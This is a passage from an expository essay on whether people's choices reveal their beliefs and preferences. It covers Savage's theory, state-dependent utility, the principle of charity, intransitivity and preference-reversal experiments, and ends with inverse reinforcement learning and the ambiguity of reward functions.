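The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the approach into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished *states*, which are ways the world might be, from *outcomes*, which are what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. Savage didn't need to start from a proposition with a credence of 1/2. If a woman would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, he concluded that she thinks rain is more likely than snow. Her preferences among enough bets of this kind rank all events by likelihood. If she can also divide the possibilities into events as improbable as we like, only one set of probabilities fits the ranking.

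Savage's theorem is that if her preferences satisfy his postulates, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Her probabilities are unique, and so are her utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. Two of the postulates are needed to read her beliefs off her bets:

- Savage's *third postulate* requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers to have it in any particular event, unless she treats that event as if it could not happen.
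- His *fourth postulate* requires that which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

We can use the theorem to infer a single set of beliefs from choices only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Utility that varies with the state is called *state-dependent*.

Suppose one man has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, and a payoff is worth the same to him in either weather. Another man has a credence of 1/4, but a payoff is worth three times as much to him in rain as in dry weather. Each can take an umbrella or leave it at home.

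| | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it is dry | Value with credence 1/2 | Value with credence 1/4 and rain counting triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

Both men take the umbrella. They would also agree about any other pair of acts, because the numbers in the last column are always one and a half times those in the column before it. Both satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and more choices of this kind would not distinguish them. We can do the same with any credences above zero. If we replace a credence of *p* in a state with *q*, and multiply the utilities in that state by *p* ÷ *q*, each product of credence and utility stays the same.

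The credence we infer from someone's choices can depend on which currency we assume is worth the same to her whatever happens, and her choices can't settle which assumption is right. In an example Baccelli gives, based on work by Schervish and colleagues, a euro will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it stays dry. A woman is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in either weather, her credence in rain is 1/2. But she is also indifferent between winning two euros if it rains and winning one euro if it doesn't. If we assume instead that a euro is worth the same to her in either weather, her credence in rain is 1/3.

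### Mr Smith's wife

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage about a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr Smith and supposes that he is a surgeon, so his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets. If she survives, *x* dollars will be worth *x* to him. If she dies, their value to him will depend on how her death affects him.

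| If she dies, he will be | *x* dollars will then be worth | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| more cautious | √*x* | he changes his mind about her chances when the prize changes |
| ascetic | −*x* | he thinks her death less likely than something impossible |
| devastated | the same, whatever *x* is | he thinks her death is impossible |
| downhearted | *x* ÷ 2 | he thinks her death is half as likely as it really seems to him, relative to her survival |

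Suppose the cautious husband has a credence of 1/2 that his wife will die. He can bet on her death or on an event with probability 1/10 in which she survives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 to him, and the other bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10. For a prize of $9, the bet on her death is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and the other is worth 0.9. He therefore prefers the bet on her death when the prize is $9 but not when it is $100, which violates Savage's fourth postulate. The ascetic husband violates the third, because he would rather not have money if she dies.

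In these two cases the decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong, but the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every postulate, so the theorist has no such sign. If the downhearted husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives as if she dies, the theorist will conclude that his credence in her survival is 2/3 and report him as more hopeful than he is.

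### When choices can separate them

Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes needed a fuller description. Mr Smith's prize is either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead. This is true, but Savage's theory requires people to rank acts that give the same outcome in every state, so Mr Smith would have to consider an act that gives him $50 with his wife alive even if she dies.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at people who can influence the events they bet on. An archer who stands to win $100 by missing the target may miss deliberately. Economists call this *moral hazard* and usually try to exclude it, because it makes bets unreliable evidence of what people believe. Drèze showed that it can also help separate beliefs from wants. But it doesn't help with Mr Smith, because he can't influence the operation.

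Several economists took Drèze's work to show that beliefs can be identified *only* if the agent has some influence. In his 2019 paper, Baccelli argues that identification depends instead on the agent using different probabilities for different acts, which people can do for reasons other than having influence.

Suppose a woman can't settle on one probability for rain. She takes seriously anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and she judges each act by whichever of these probabilities makes it look worst. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. She uses 1/4 for an act that pays better in rain, and 3/4 for an act that pays better when it is dry. To describe her with different beliefs, we would multiply her utilities by some number *a* in rain and *b* when it is dry, and divide her probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities still have to add up to 1 in each case:

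(1/4) ÷ *a* + (3/4) ÷ *b* = 1

(3/4) ÷ *a* + (1/4) ÷ *b* = 1

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, so no other description of this kind fits her. A man with a single credence of 1/2 gives us only one equation:

(1/2) ÷ *a* + (1/2) ÷ *b* = 1

This has infinitely many solutions. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 2/3, the credence in rain is 1/4 and payoffs count three times as much if it rains. Baccelli proves that, with more than two states, the beliefs are unique if the agent uses as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

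This is a limited success. We have to assume that the multipliers *a* and *b* are the same for every act, which choices can't confirm either. And the woman's range of probabilities may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs, so we may have separated her beliefs from one kind of want but mixed them with another. Baccelli concludes that choices never identify the beliefs of an agent who maximises expected utility and can't influence the events. This is awkward, because expected utility is the usual standard of rational choice.

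Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about hypothetical situations. We might ask Mr Smith whether he would rather have $50 with his wife alive or $100 with his wife dead, and then ask him about lotteries over such outcomes. Because we state the probabilities, his own opinion of the operation doesn't matter, and we can learn from his answers what money is worth to him in each case. We can then go back to his bets and work out what he believes. The method can even show that the devastated husband ignores bets on his wife's death because money would mean nothing to him, not because he thinks she can't die. But nobody can offer Mr Smith a real choice between these lotteries, since they require different probabilities of his wife's death. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some way like this.

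In Jeffrey's decision theory, whose central theorem comes from the mathematician Ethan Bolker, preferences determine beliefs even less. The theory values a proposition by how good it would be to learn that it is true. Suppose a gardener gives rain and dry weather a credence of 1/2 each, and values rain at 1 and dry weather at −1. If we multiply each credence by 1 + (value ÷ 2) and divide the corresponding value by the same factor, rain has a credence of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, while dry weather has a credence of 1/4 and a value of −2. The gardener still ranks rain above no news and no news above dry weather, but now thinks rain is three times as likely as dry weather. The credences are unique only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be.

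### Charity

In practice, we are rarely this unsure about what other people believe. If a man sees the same black clouds as we do and takes his umbrella, we assume he expects rain about as much as we do.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how we could work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Karl's beliefs and wants have to make sense of his behaviour, but many combinations would do that. So Lewis adds a *principle of charity*, by which we assume that Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has led. Roughly, these are the beliefs and wants we would have had with his evidence and upbringing.

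We can use the principle of charity to choose between Anna's motives and Ben's. If a doctor has the same test results as we do, and we think they make illness 20% likely, we should assume that she thinks so too. If she then treats the patient, she must consider a missed case more than four times as bad as a false alarm. The principle also gives the right explanation of the devastated husband. We know that grief can make money seem worthless, and we would find it strange for a surgeon to believe that his wife couldn't die.

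Because Lewis's principle refers to the agent's evidence, it allows us to say that Romeo believed Juliet was dead. His servant had told him so, and the letter explaining the plan never reached him. With that evidence, we would have believed it too. If charity instead meant taking people to agree with us as often as possible, it would count against thinking that Romeo believed this, since we know Juliet was alive.

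To apply the principle, we need to know what evidence the agent has, and to assume that she responds to it much as we would and wants the sorts of things we find it reasonable to want. These assumptions can conflict. Köszegi and Rabin describe someone who watches a coin land heads several times and then accepts a lower payoff to bet on tails. We could say that he believes the chance is still one half but especially enjoys winning money when the result changes, or that he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks tails is "due". Köszegi and Rabin find the false belief much more plausible. They are surely right, but they have to be less charitable about his reasoning to attribute an ordinary want to him.

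Lewis thought that principles like charity are part of what it means to have beliefs and wants at all. If so, there is no further truth about Karl's beliefs and wants beyond the most charitable theory that fits his behaviour. This is hard to accept when someone has unusual wants. A doctor who hardly minds missing a case, but who badly overestimates the risk of illness, might treat the same patients as Anna. Charity would lead us to wrongly attribute beliefs and wants like Anna's to this doctor.

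### Mental states or patterns in choice?

*Mentalists* argue that preferences are states of mind that help to cause choices. If a preference were only a pattern in choices, it seems that we could find it by looking at choices alone, but we also need to know the person's beliefs. *Behaviourists* about preference hold that, at least in economics, ascribing a preference to someone is only a way of describing what she does or would choose.

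In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, the mentalists Dietrich and List (2012) compare preferences and beliefs to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists take to be real although they can't observe them directly. Hausman holds that a preference is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", a ranking that includes everything that influences a person's choice except her beliefs and constraints. He points out that we often have preferences about things we can't choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but we explain her vote by which candidate she wants to win. Her past votes help us predict how she will vote between two new candidates only because they are evidence of the policies and personalities she prefers.

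Thoma (2021, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that we need to know people's beliefs, but uses them only to describe their options. Tony thought Pizza Vesuvio was closed, so it wasn't one of his options. Romeo thought he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, so his choice didn't reveal how he ranked life with her. Thoma thinks a preference can still be just a pattern in actual or hypothetical choices, once we describe the options as the agent sees them.

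Hausman replies that, in that case, Tony and Vincent made different choices even though both walked into the same restaurant, so we can no longer observe what they chose. He adds that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. If we say that Tony would go to Pizza Vesuvio if he believed it was open, we are saying that he now has a disposition that depends on a belief, and Hausman counts that disposition as a mental state.

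Beck objects to Thoma's rule for deciding which beliefs to include, which is to mention a feature of an option if believing that it was present or absent would change what the agent chose. Beck argues that these will be just the features the agent cares about, so the rule brings the agent's wants back in under another name. Thoma could answer that we can discover which features matter by changing people's beliefs and watching what they do, without any theory of why those features matter. That seems a fair answer, but the experimenter would still have to know which beliefs she had changed.

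Behaviourists, who hold that a preference is only a pattern of choices, also have to say how it could explain any one of those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that not all explanations identify causes. On a *unificationist* view, we can explain something by showing that it fits a pattern covering many other cases. If one ranking accounts for a thousand of a shopper's purchases, we learn something about each purchase by seeing that it fits the ranking.

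Beck doubts that this is all economists want from preferences, since they also use them to say what would happen if something changed. Suppose a woman reaches for coffee but takes tea because somebody jogs her arm. We wouldn't expect her to pick tea over coffee in a lottery the next day, as we would if something had changed her taste for tea. Beck concludes that the link between her choices is whatever produces them both.

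Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, questions whether there is a sharp line between the two sides. Dietrich and List are *functionalists*, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Clarke argues that their hypotheses about preferences reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, which a behaviourist can accept. Beck thinks that a functionalist still says more. Suppose we see a woman only on days without meetings, and she always chooses coffee. "She always prefers coffee" perfectly summarises what we saw. But as a claim about what produces her choices, it is false if she would choose tea before an important meeting. A behaviourist who allows hypothetical choices can also say that it is false.

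Hausman has also moved some way towards the other side. He accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs, and he now offers his own account only for human beings. The remaining dispute is partly about which explanations economists should aim for. It doesn't affect the difficulty with Tony, because Thoma and Hausman both need to know whether Tony thought Pizza Vesuvio was open.

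### Asking people what they believe

An obvious remedy is to ask people what they believe. Economists long preferred to infer beliefs from choices or to assume that people's expectations were accurate. In "Measuring Expectations" (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that the profession should ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. He drew on surveys since the early 1990s in which people had given probabilities for important events in their own lives.

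In an experiment called the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A proposer who offers half may be generous, or she may be afraid that the other player will reject anything less. Asking about her beliefs can help distinguish these motives. Suppose she is sure that an equal offer will be accepted, and we ask how likely the other player is to accept $2. If she says 40%, she would expect the lower offer to earn her 0.4 × $8 = $3.20 on average, which is less than the $5 she keeps by offering half, so selfishness could explain her choice. If she says 90%, she would expect it to earn her $7.20, so she can't have offered half to maximise her average earnings.

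Jayson Lusk, Ted Schroeder and Glynn Tonsor applied the idea to food in "Distinguishing beliefs from preferences in food choice" (2014). Many earlier studies had measured how much extra people would pay for foods with particular features, without asking whether people believed those foods were safer, healthier or better. In three experimental studies, Lusk and his colleagues measured these beliefs as well as choices, and fitted models that separated beliefs from preferences. They found that taking beliefs into account could substantially change the interpretation of the results.

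Suppose two shoppers will each pay $2 extra for a steak with a certain label. One values safe meat at $20 and thinks the label raises the chance of safety by ten percentage points. The other values it at $4 and thinks the label raises the chance by fifty points. If the label makes no difference to safety, telling them so should remove the extra $2 in both cases. But if it raises the chance by ten points, telling them so should leave the first shopper's extra payment at $2 and cut the second's to 40 cents.

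Asking people what they believe also requires assumptions. Hausman notes that if Amy says "I believe that P", we can conclude that she believes it only if we assume she is trying to tell the truth. Researchers sometimes pay people more when their stated probabilities turn out to be accurate, but this turns the answer back into a bet. Baccelli imagines an expert on the politics of a remote country who believes that one candidate will win the election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. If we pay her for accuracy, she has a reason to say that he has no chance, because she will care about the money only if he loses. Without payment, she may tell us that he is going to win.

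## Do people's choices show a stable ordering?

A preference ordering can explain a person's choice only if she had it before she chose, and we can use it to predict her next choice only if it lasts. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have looked for choices that no stable ordering could produce, and have found quite a few. They still disagree about whether people have no settled ordering, or have one and make mistakes when acting on it.

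### Going round in circles

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but doesn't trust small differences in IQ scores. If two applicants score within three points of each other, she hires the more experienced one, and otherwise she hires the one with the higher score. Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Beth has 122 and four years, and Cara has 124 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Beth and Beth to Cara, but she prefers Cara to Ann because Cara's IQ is four points higher.

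The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to tempt people into following a rule like this.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could easily see a 25-cent difference in the prize, but could hardly see a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning. He expected some of them to choose by the prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

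Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to do this. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, knowing they would play one of their choices for real money. The first student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he picked a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices. For five of those six, Tversky judged the cycles too large to be due to chance. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

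Because he had selected the students, Tversky could show only that some people reliably choose in cycles, which was all he had set out to show. In 1985, however, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one student's cycle was significant.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection. A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that she ever had a cyclical preference. The woman whose three moods gave her three different rankings of coffee, tea and water had a majority cycle too, although she had a perfectly good ranking at every moment. So they tested only whether a student could have had *some* transitive ranking each time he chose. If he could, his choice frequencies must satisfy

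P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Tversky's first student picked a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. If he always had a ranking, even if it changed, he must have ranked a above c and c above e at least 30% of the time, so he should have picked a over e at least that often. He did so in three of 20 choices (15%), when we would expect at least six. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that if his underlying frequencies satisfied this condition, chance would still produce departures as large as his about a third of the time. Only one of the eight students departed from the condition by a statistically significant amount.

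They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose among modern versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the condition significantly, both from the same student. The condition isn't easy to meet by accident. When the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 patterns that broke it, none of the results satisfied it.

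This is a strong defence of transitivity but not of a stable ordering, because the model lets a person switch between the 120 ways of ranking five gambles without ties from one choice to the next.

The rarity of cycles is also weaker evidence for a stable ordering than it may seem. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing rarely produce cycles, so a person who seldom chooses in a cycle may be choosing randomly rather than following a fixed ordering with occasional mistakes.

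### Fast cycles

If cycles come from noise, they should involve close calls, and people take longer over close calls. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used this to separate noise from preference. They count someone as preferring x to y only if, whatever deadline we set, she has picked x within the deadline at least as often as y. One person in their data chose among three lotteries:

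- a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, 65% of the time
- a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, 90% of the time
- a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400, 60% of the time

All three preferences passed the test, so the researchers count this as a real cycle. Another person's choices formed a similar cycle, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so the cycle might have been noise.

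When applied to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, the method could establish every preference in about a fifth of the possible cycles in the first and just over half in the second. Among these, the preferences were actually circular in 19% of cases in the first experiment and 14% in the second.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive preferences could explain these cycles, even if the preferences change from moment to moment. That conclusion depends on how the speed of a choice is related to preference. Suppose the woman with three moods takes equally long over every choice. She picks coffee over tea two-thirds of the time, so coffee will be ahead at every deadline. Tea will likewise be ahead of water, and water ahead of coffee, so the method will wrongly report a real cycle. The researchers exclude this case by assuming that people choose faster when the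 gap between the options is larger. Tea is two places above coffee in the one mood where she prefers it, but coffee is never more than one place above tea. She should therefore be quicker when she picks tea, so coffee would not be ahead at every deadline. Psychologists have confirmed the link between speed and difficulty many times, so the assumption is reasonable. The evidence for real cycles is good, but not as conclusive as the researchers claim.

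A person may even choose in cycles by following a sensible rule exactly. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. When we compare two lotteries by drawing a prize from each, A beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice.

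Some attempts to produce cycles fail. *Risky decision making* reports an experiment on a mistake many undergraduates make, choosing a gamble that is worse than the alternative in every respect that matters. The researchers expected students to avoid the mistake in simpler comparisons, which would have led to cycles. After allowing for errors, they found very few truly intransitive students, if any. But the students made the mistake less and less often as the experiment went on, so their choices changed even though they weren't cyclical.

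### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Consider two bets with almost the same average winnings, about $3.86 and $3.85:

- The *P bet* gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The *$ bet* gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small win (the P bet) over one with a lower chance of a larger win (the $ bet), but ask a higher price for the $ bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found this *preference reversal* in three experiments, described in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They had 261 male undergraduates choose between the bets in each pair and later price each bet separately. They explained the result by how people arrive at a price. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the chance of losing,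 so a large prize, such as $16, has a large influence on the price. She has no such starting point when she chooses between two bets. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports the same reversals among gamblers in a casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments were flawed. In 1979 they listed possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to rule them out. Paying people according to their decisions didn't remove the reversals. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted in all of Grether and Plott's variations, although James Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996.

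Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $7. If she would trade at her own prices, we could sell her the $ bet for $7, let her swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for $4. She would again hold neither bet but have $3 less. Her preferences seem to form a cycle: she values the $ bet the same as $7, prefers $7 to $4, values $4 the same as the P bet, and prefers the P bet to the $ bet.

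But she may have given the wrong price. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman checked this in 1990 by also offering people a fixed sum between their two prices, such as $5. If the woman takes $5 over the $ bet that she priced at $7, her price was too high by the standard of her own choices. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for about two-thirds of the reversals, and only about a tenth involved cycles in people's choices. So preference reversal is mostly a conflict between two ways of asking people what they prefer, and a single ranking may still fit her choices. But to call this ranking her true one, we need a reason to trust her choices over her prices.

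### Prices from nowhere

For "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, and some really had to buy. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

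If we saw only one student's prices, we would find nothing wrong with them, because they are consistent with one another and would respond sensibly if we changed the goods. The student's ranking of the goods against money seems arbitrary, but the order of the goods themselves hardly depends on the number, so at least this part of the ranking could well have existed beforehand.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce an effect as large as the original. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found that the number made no difference to how much they valued the wine. A random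 number can probably influence what people will pay, but the keyboard result is poor evidence of how large that influence usually is.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in a few trials they used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. People noticed only about 13% of these switches at the time, and many gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the woman's earrings when the one they had picked wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

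Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about why they acted, and here the participants explain a choice they never made. This is a problem for anyone who wants to discover preferences by asking people for their reasons. The participants may still have slightly preferred one face and forgotten which it was. But if someone had a strong and settled preference, we would expect her to object when she got the wrong face. The same group later switched samples of jam and tea in a supermarket, and most shoppers failed to notice, although they noticed more often when the flavours were very different.

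The researchers also found that people who had been given the face they hadn't chosen were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. The trick may therefore have helped to create a new preference as well as exposing a weak one, because people came to like what they thought they had chosen.

### Consistency over a budget

Experiments with budgets give more evidence of a stable ordering. In "Who Is (More) Rational?" (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had 1,182 Dutch adults each make 25 decisions. Each time, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The price of putting money in each account changed between decisions.

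Participants scored about 0.88 on average on Afriat's index, where 1 means perfect consistency. Simulated people who chose at random scored much lower. More consistent participants also tended to have more wealth than others with similar incomes and education, which would be hard to explain if people were just making up their choices on the spot.

Even so, participants made all 25 decisions using the same two accounts on the same screen. Someone who settled on a level of risk in the first few decisions and stuck to it would score as well as someone who had known her preference for years. The students in the 2003 experiment also gave consistent answers after an arbitrary start. To tell whether an ordering existed beforehand, we would have to ask in a different way, or ask again a month later, and see whether we get the same ordering.

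### Errors in an ordering, or no ordering yet

On one reading of these experiments, each person has a true ordering, and the anomalies are errors in expressing it. On the other, people construct their preferences when they have to choose or name a price, from whatever the task brings to mind. Random errors fit both readings, but systematic effects are harder to explain on the first. If a woman's price for the $ bet varies around $7, averaging a hundred of her answers will give us a very good estimate of $7, but it won't bring us closer to the value her choices imply.

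Economists who want to know what would make people better off by their own standards often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman, who defends this approach, calls it *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it assumes each of us has a rational agent inside, trapped in a psychological shell that stops it from getting what it wants. They complain that economists take this agent's rationality for granted without explaining how it thinks.

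Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for those who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. The likely explanation is that losing a mug feels worse than failing to gain one. That explains the difference but doesn't show which figure is mistaken, and there is no better reason to think the midpoint, $5.12, is right.

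Cass Sunstein and Thaler describe bad decisions as ones people would not make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Suppose a student who wants $7 for her mug met all these conditions. She could work out everything that would follow from keeping or selling it, but she would still have to decide how much she cared about having it. Infante and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to blame such choices on errors in reasoning.

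They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies often sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and many customers don't choose the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less. Here we have a standard that doesn't depend on how the customer sees the tariffs, but we have no equivalent standard for the mug.

The best defence of recovering preferences starts from cases like the tariffs and leaves some conflicts unresolved. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that we count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however we present the choice. Suppose a student would give the median answer both as a chooser and as a seller. In either role she takes the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so we can rank the mug between the two amounts. At $5 her choice depends on how we ask, so we leave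 the mug and $5 unranked. The resulting ordering is incomplete, but we can get it without assuming an inner agent or deciding which answer was the error.

A more ambitious defence, which Plott called the *discovered preference hypothesis*, is that people find out what they want through practice. Cox and Grether's success in reducing preference reversals supports this, as does List's finding that experienced traders of sports cards are less reluctant than beginners to part with what they own. But practice can also create a preference, as it seems to have done for people who received the wrong photograph. The idea that people are discovering their preferences is most convincing when those with different starting points come to make the same choices. For most of what we choose, nobody has checked whether this happens.

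In Allais's paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. No utilities for the three outcomes can make both choices maximise expected utility. We can still rank the four options in a way that fits both choices, so the choices count against expected utility but not against an ordering. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which include choices of this kind. They replicated most of the original patterns, though the effects were often weaker.

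Hunger makes it harder to say what a person's ordering is. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack, delivered a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar over an apple than people who chose just after lunch, even when both groups' snacks were due at the same time of day. If the snack is due in the late afternoon, we might trust the hungry choice, because a hungry worker has a better idea of how she will feel when she eats it. But a worker who orders the apple after lunch may know that she will want the Mars bar next week, and order the apple for that reason.

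## Can an algorithm recover an agent's goal from its behaviour?

A choice between two drinks is a single act, but much of what people and animals do is a sequence of steps. Most of these steps matter only because of where they lead, as when someone walks down a corridor to reach a room. To infer a goal from such a sequence, we have to work out what each step was leading to. Since about 2000, computer scientists have written programs that try to do this.

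Computer scientists call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped it would help machines learn tasks by watching experts, and help scientists find out what reward a natural system pursues.

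Suppose we are watching a cat that lives in two rooms.

- A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. The cat is either in the hall or in the kitchen.
- An *action* is something it can do in a state. Each minute, the cat stays where it is or moves to the other room.
- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. This cat moves to the kitchen if it is in the hall, and stays if it is in the kitchen.
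- The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much less a reward counts for each minute of delay. If γ is 0.5, a reward in a minute's time counts half as much as the same reward now.

We know the rooms and the policy, and we want a reward function under which no other policy would collect more discounted reward. One such function gives the cat 1 for every minute that ends in the kitchen and 0 for every minute that ends in the hall. If the cat goes straight to the kitchen and stays there, it collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, but if it waits in the hall for a minute first, it collects 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

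### Many rewards for one policy

Many other reward functions fit the cat's policy equally well. If every minute gives the same reward, all policies are equally good, including the cat's. We can also double all the rewards, or add 3 to each, and the same policy will still be best, as with the utilities in the café example.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious kind of ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state *s* any number we like, called its potential and written Φ(*s*). Then, whenever the agent goes from *s* to *s′*, add to its reward

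F = γ × Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

This is *potential shaping*. If we give the hall a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 4, the cat's rewards become:

| Minute | Old reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall to kitchen | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 3 |
| staying in the hall | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| staying in the kitchen | 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −1 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

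Going to the kitchen and staying there is now worth 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2, and waiting a minute first is worth 1, exactly as before. From the kitchen, staying is worth −2, while stepping out and coming back is worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3. So the cat should behave just as it did. But where we would have said that it likes being in the kitchen, we would now say that it likes arriving there, mildly dislikes every minute there, and stays because leaving would be worse.

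Adding potentials doesn't change which path is best for the cat, because each room's potential is added when the cat enters and subtracted in the next minute. Over a whole path, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting room, which the cat can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, apart from rescaling, this is the only change to a reward function that is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour the same in every environment.

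Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives the program a single answer, but we have no reason to think it is the right one, since a real cat may only slightly prefer the kitchen.

### What more mazes can settle

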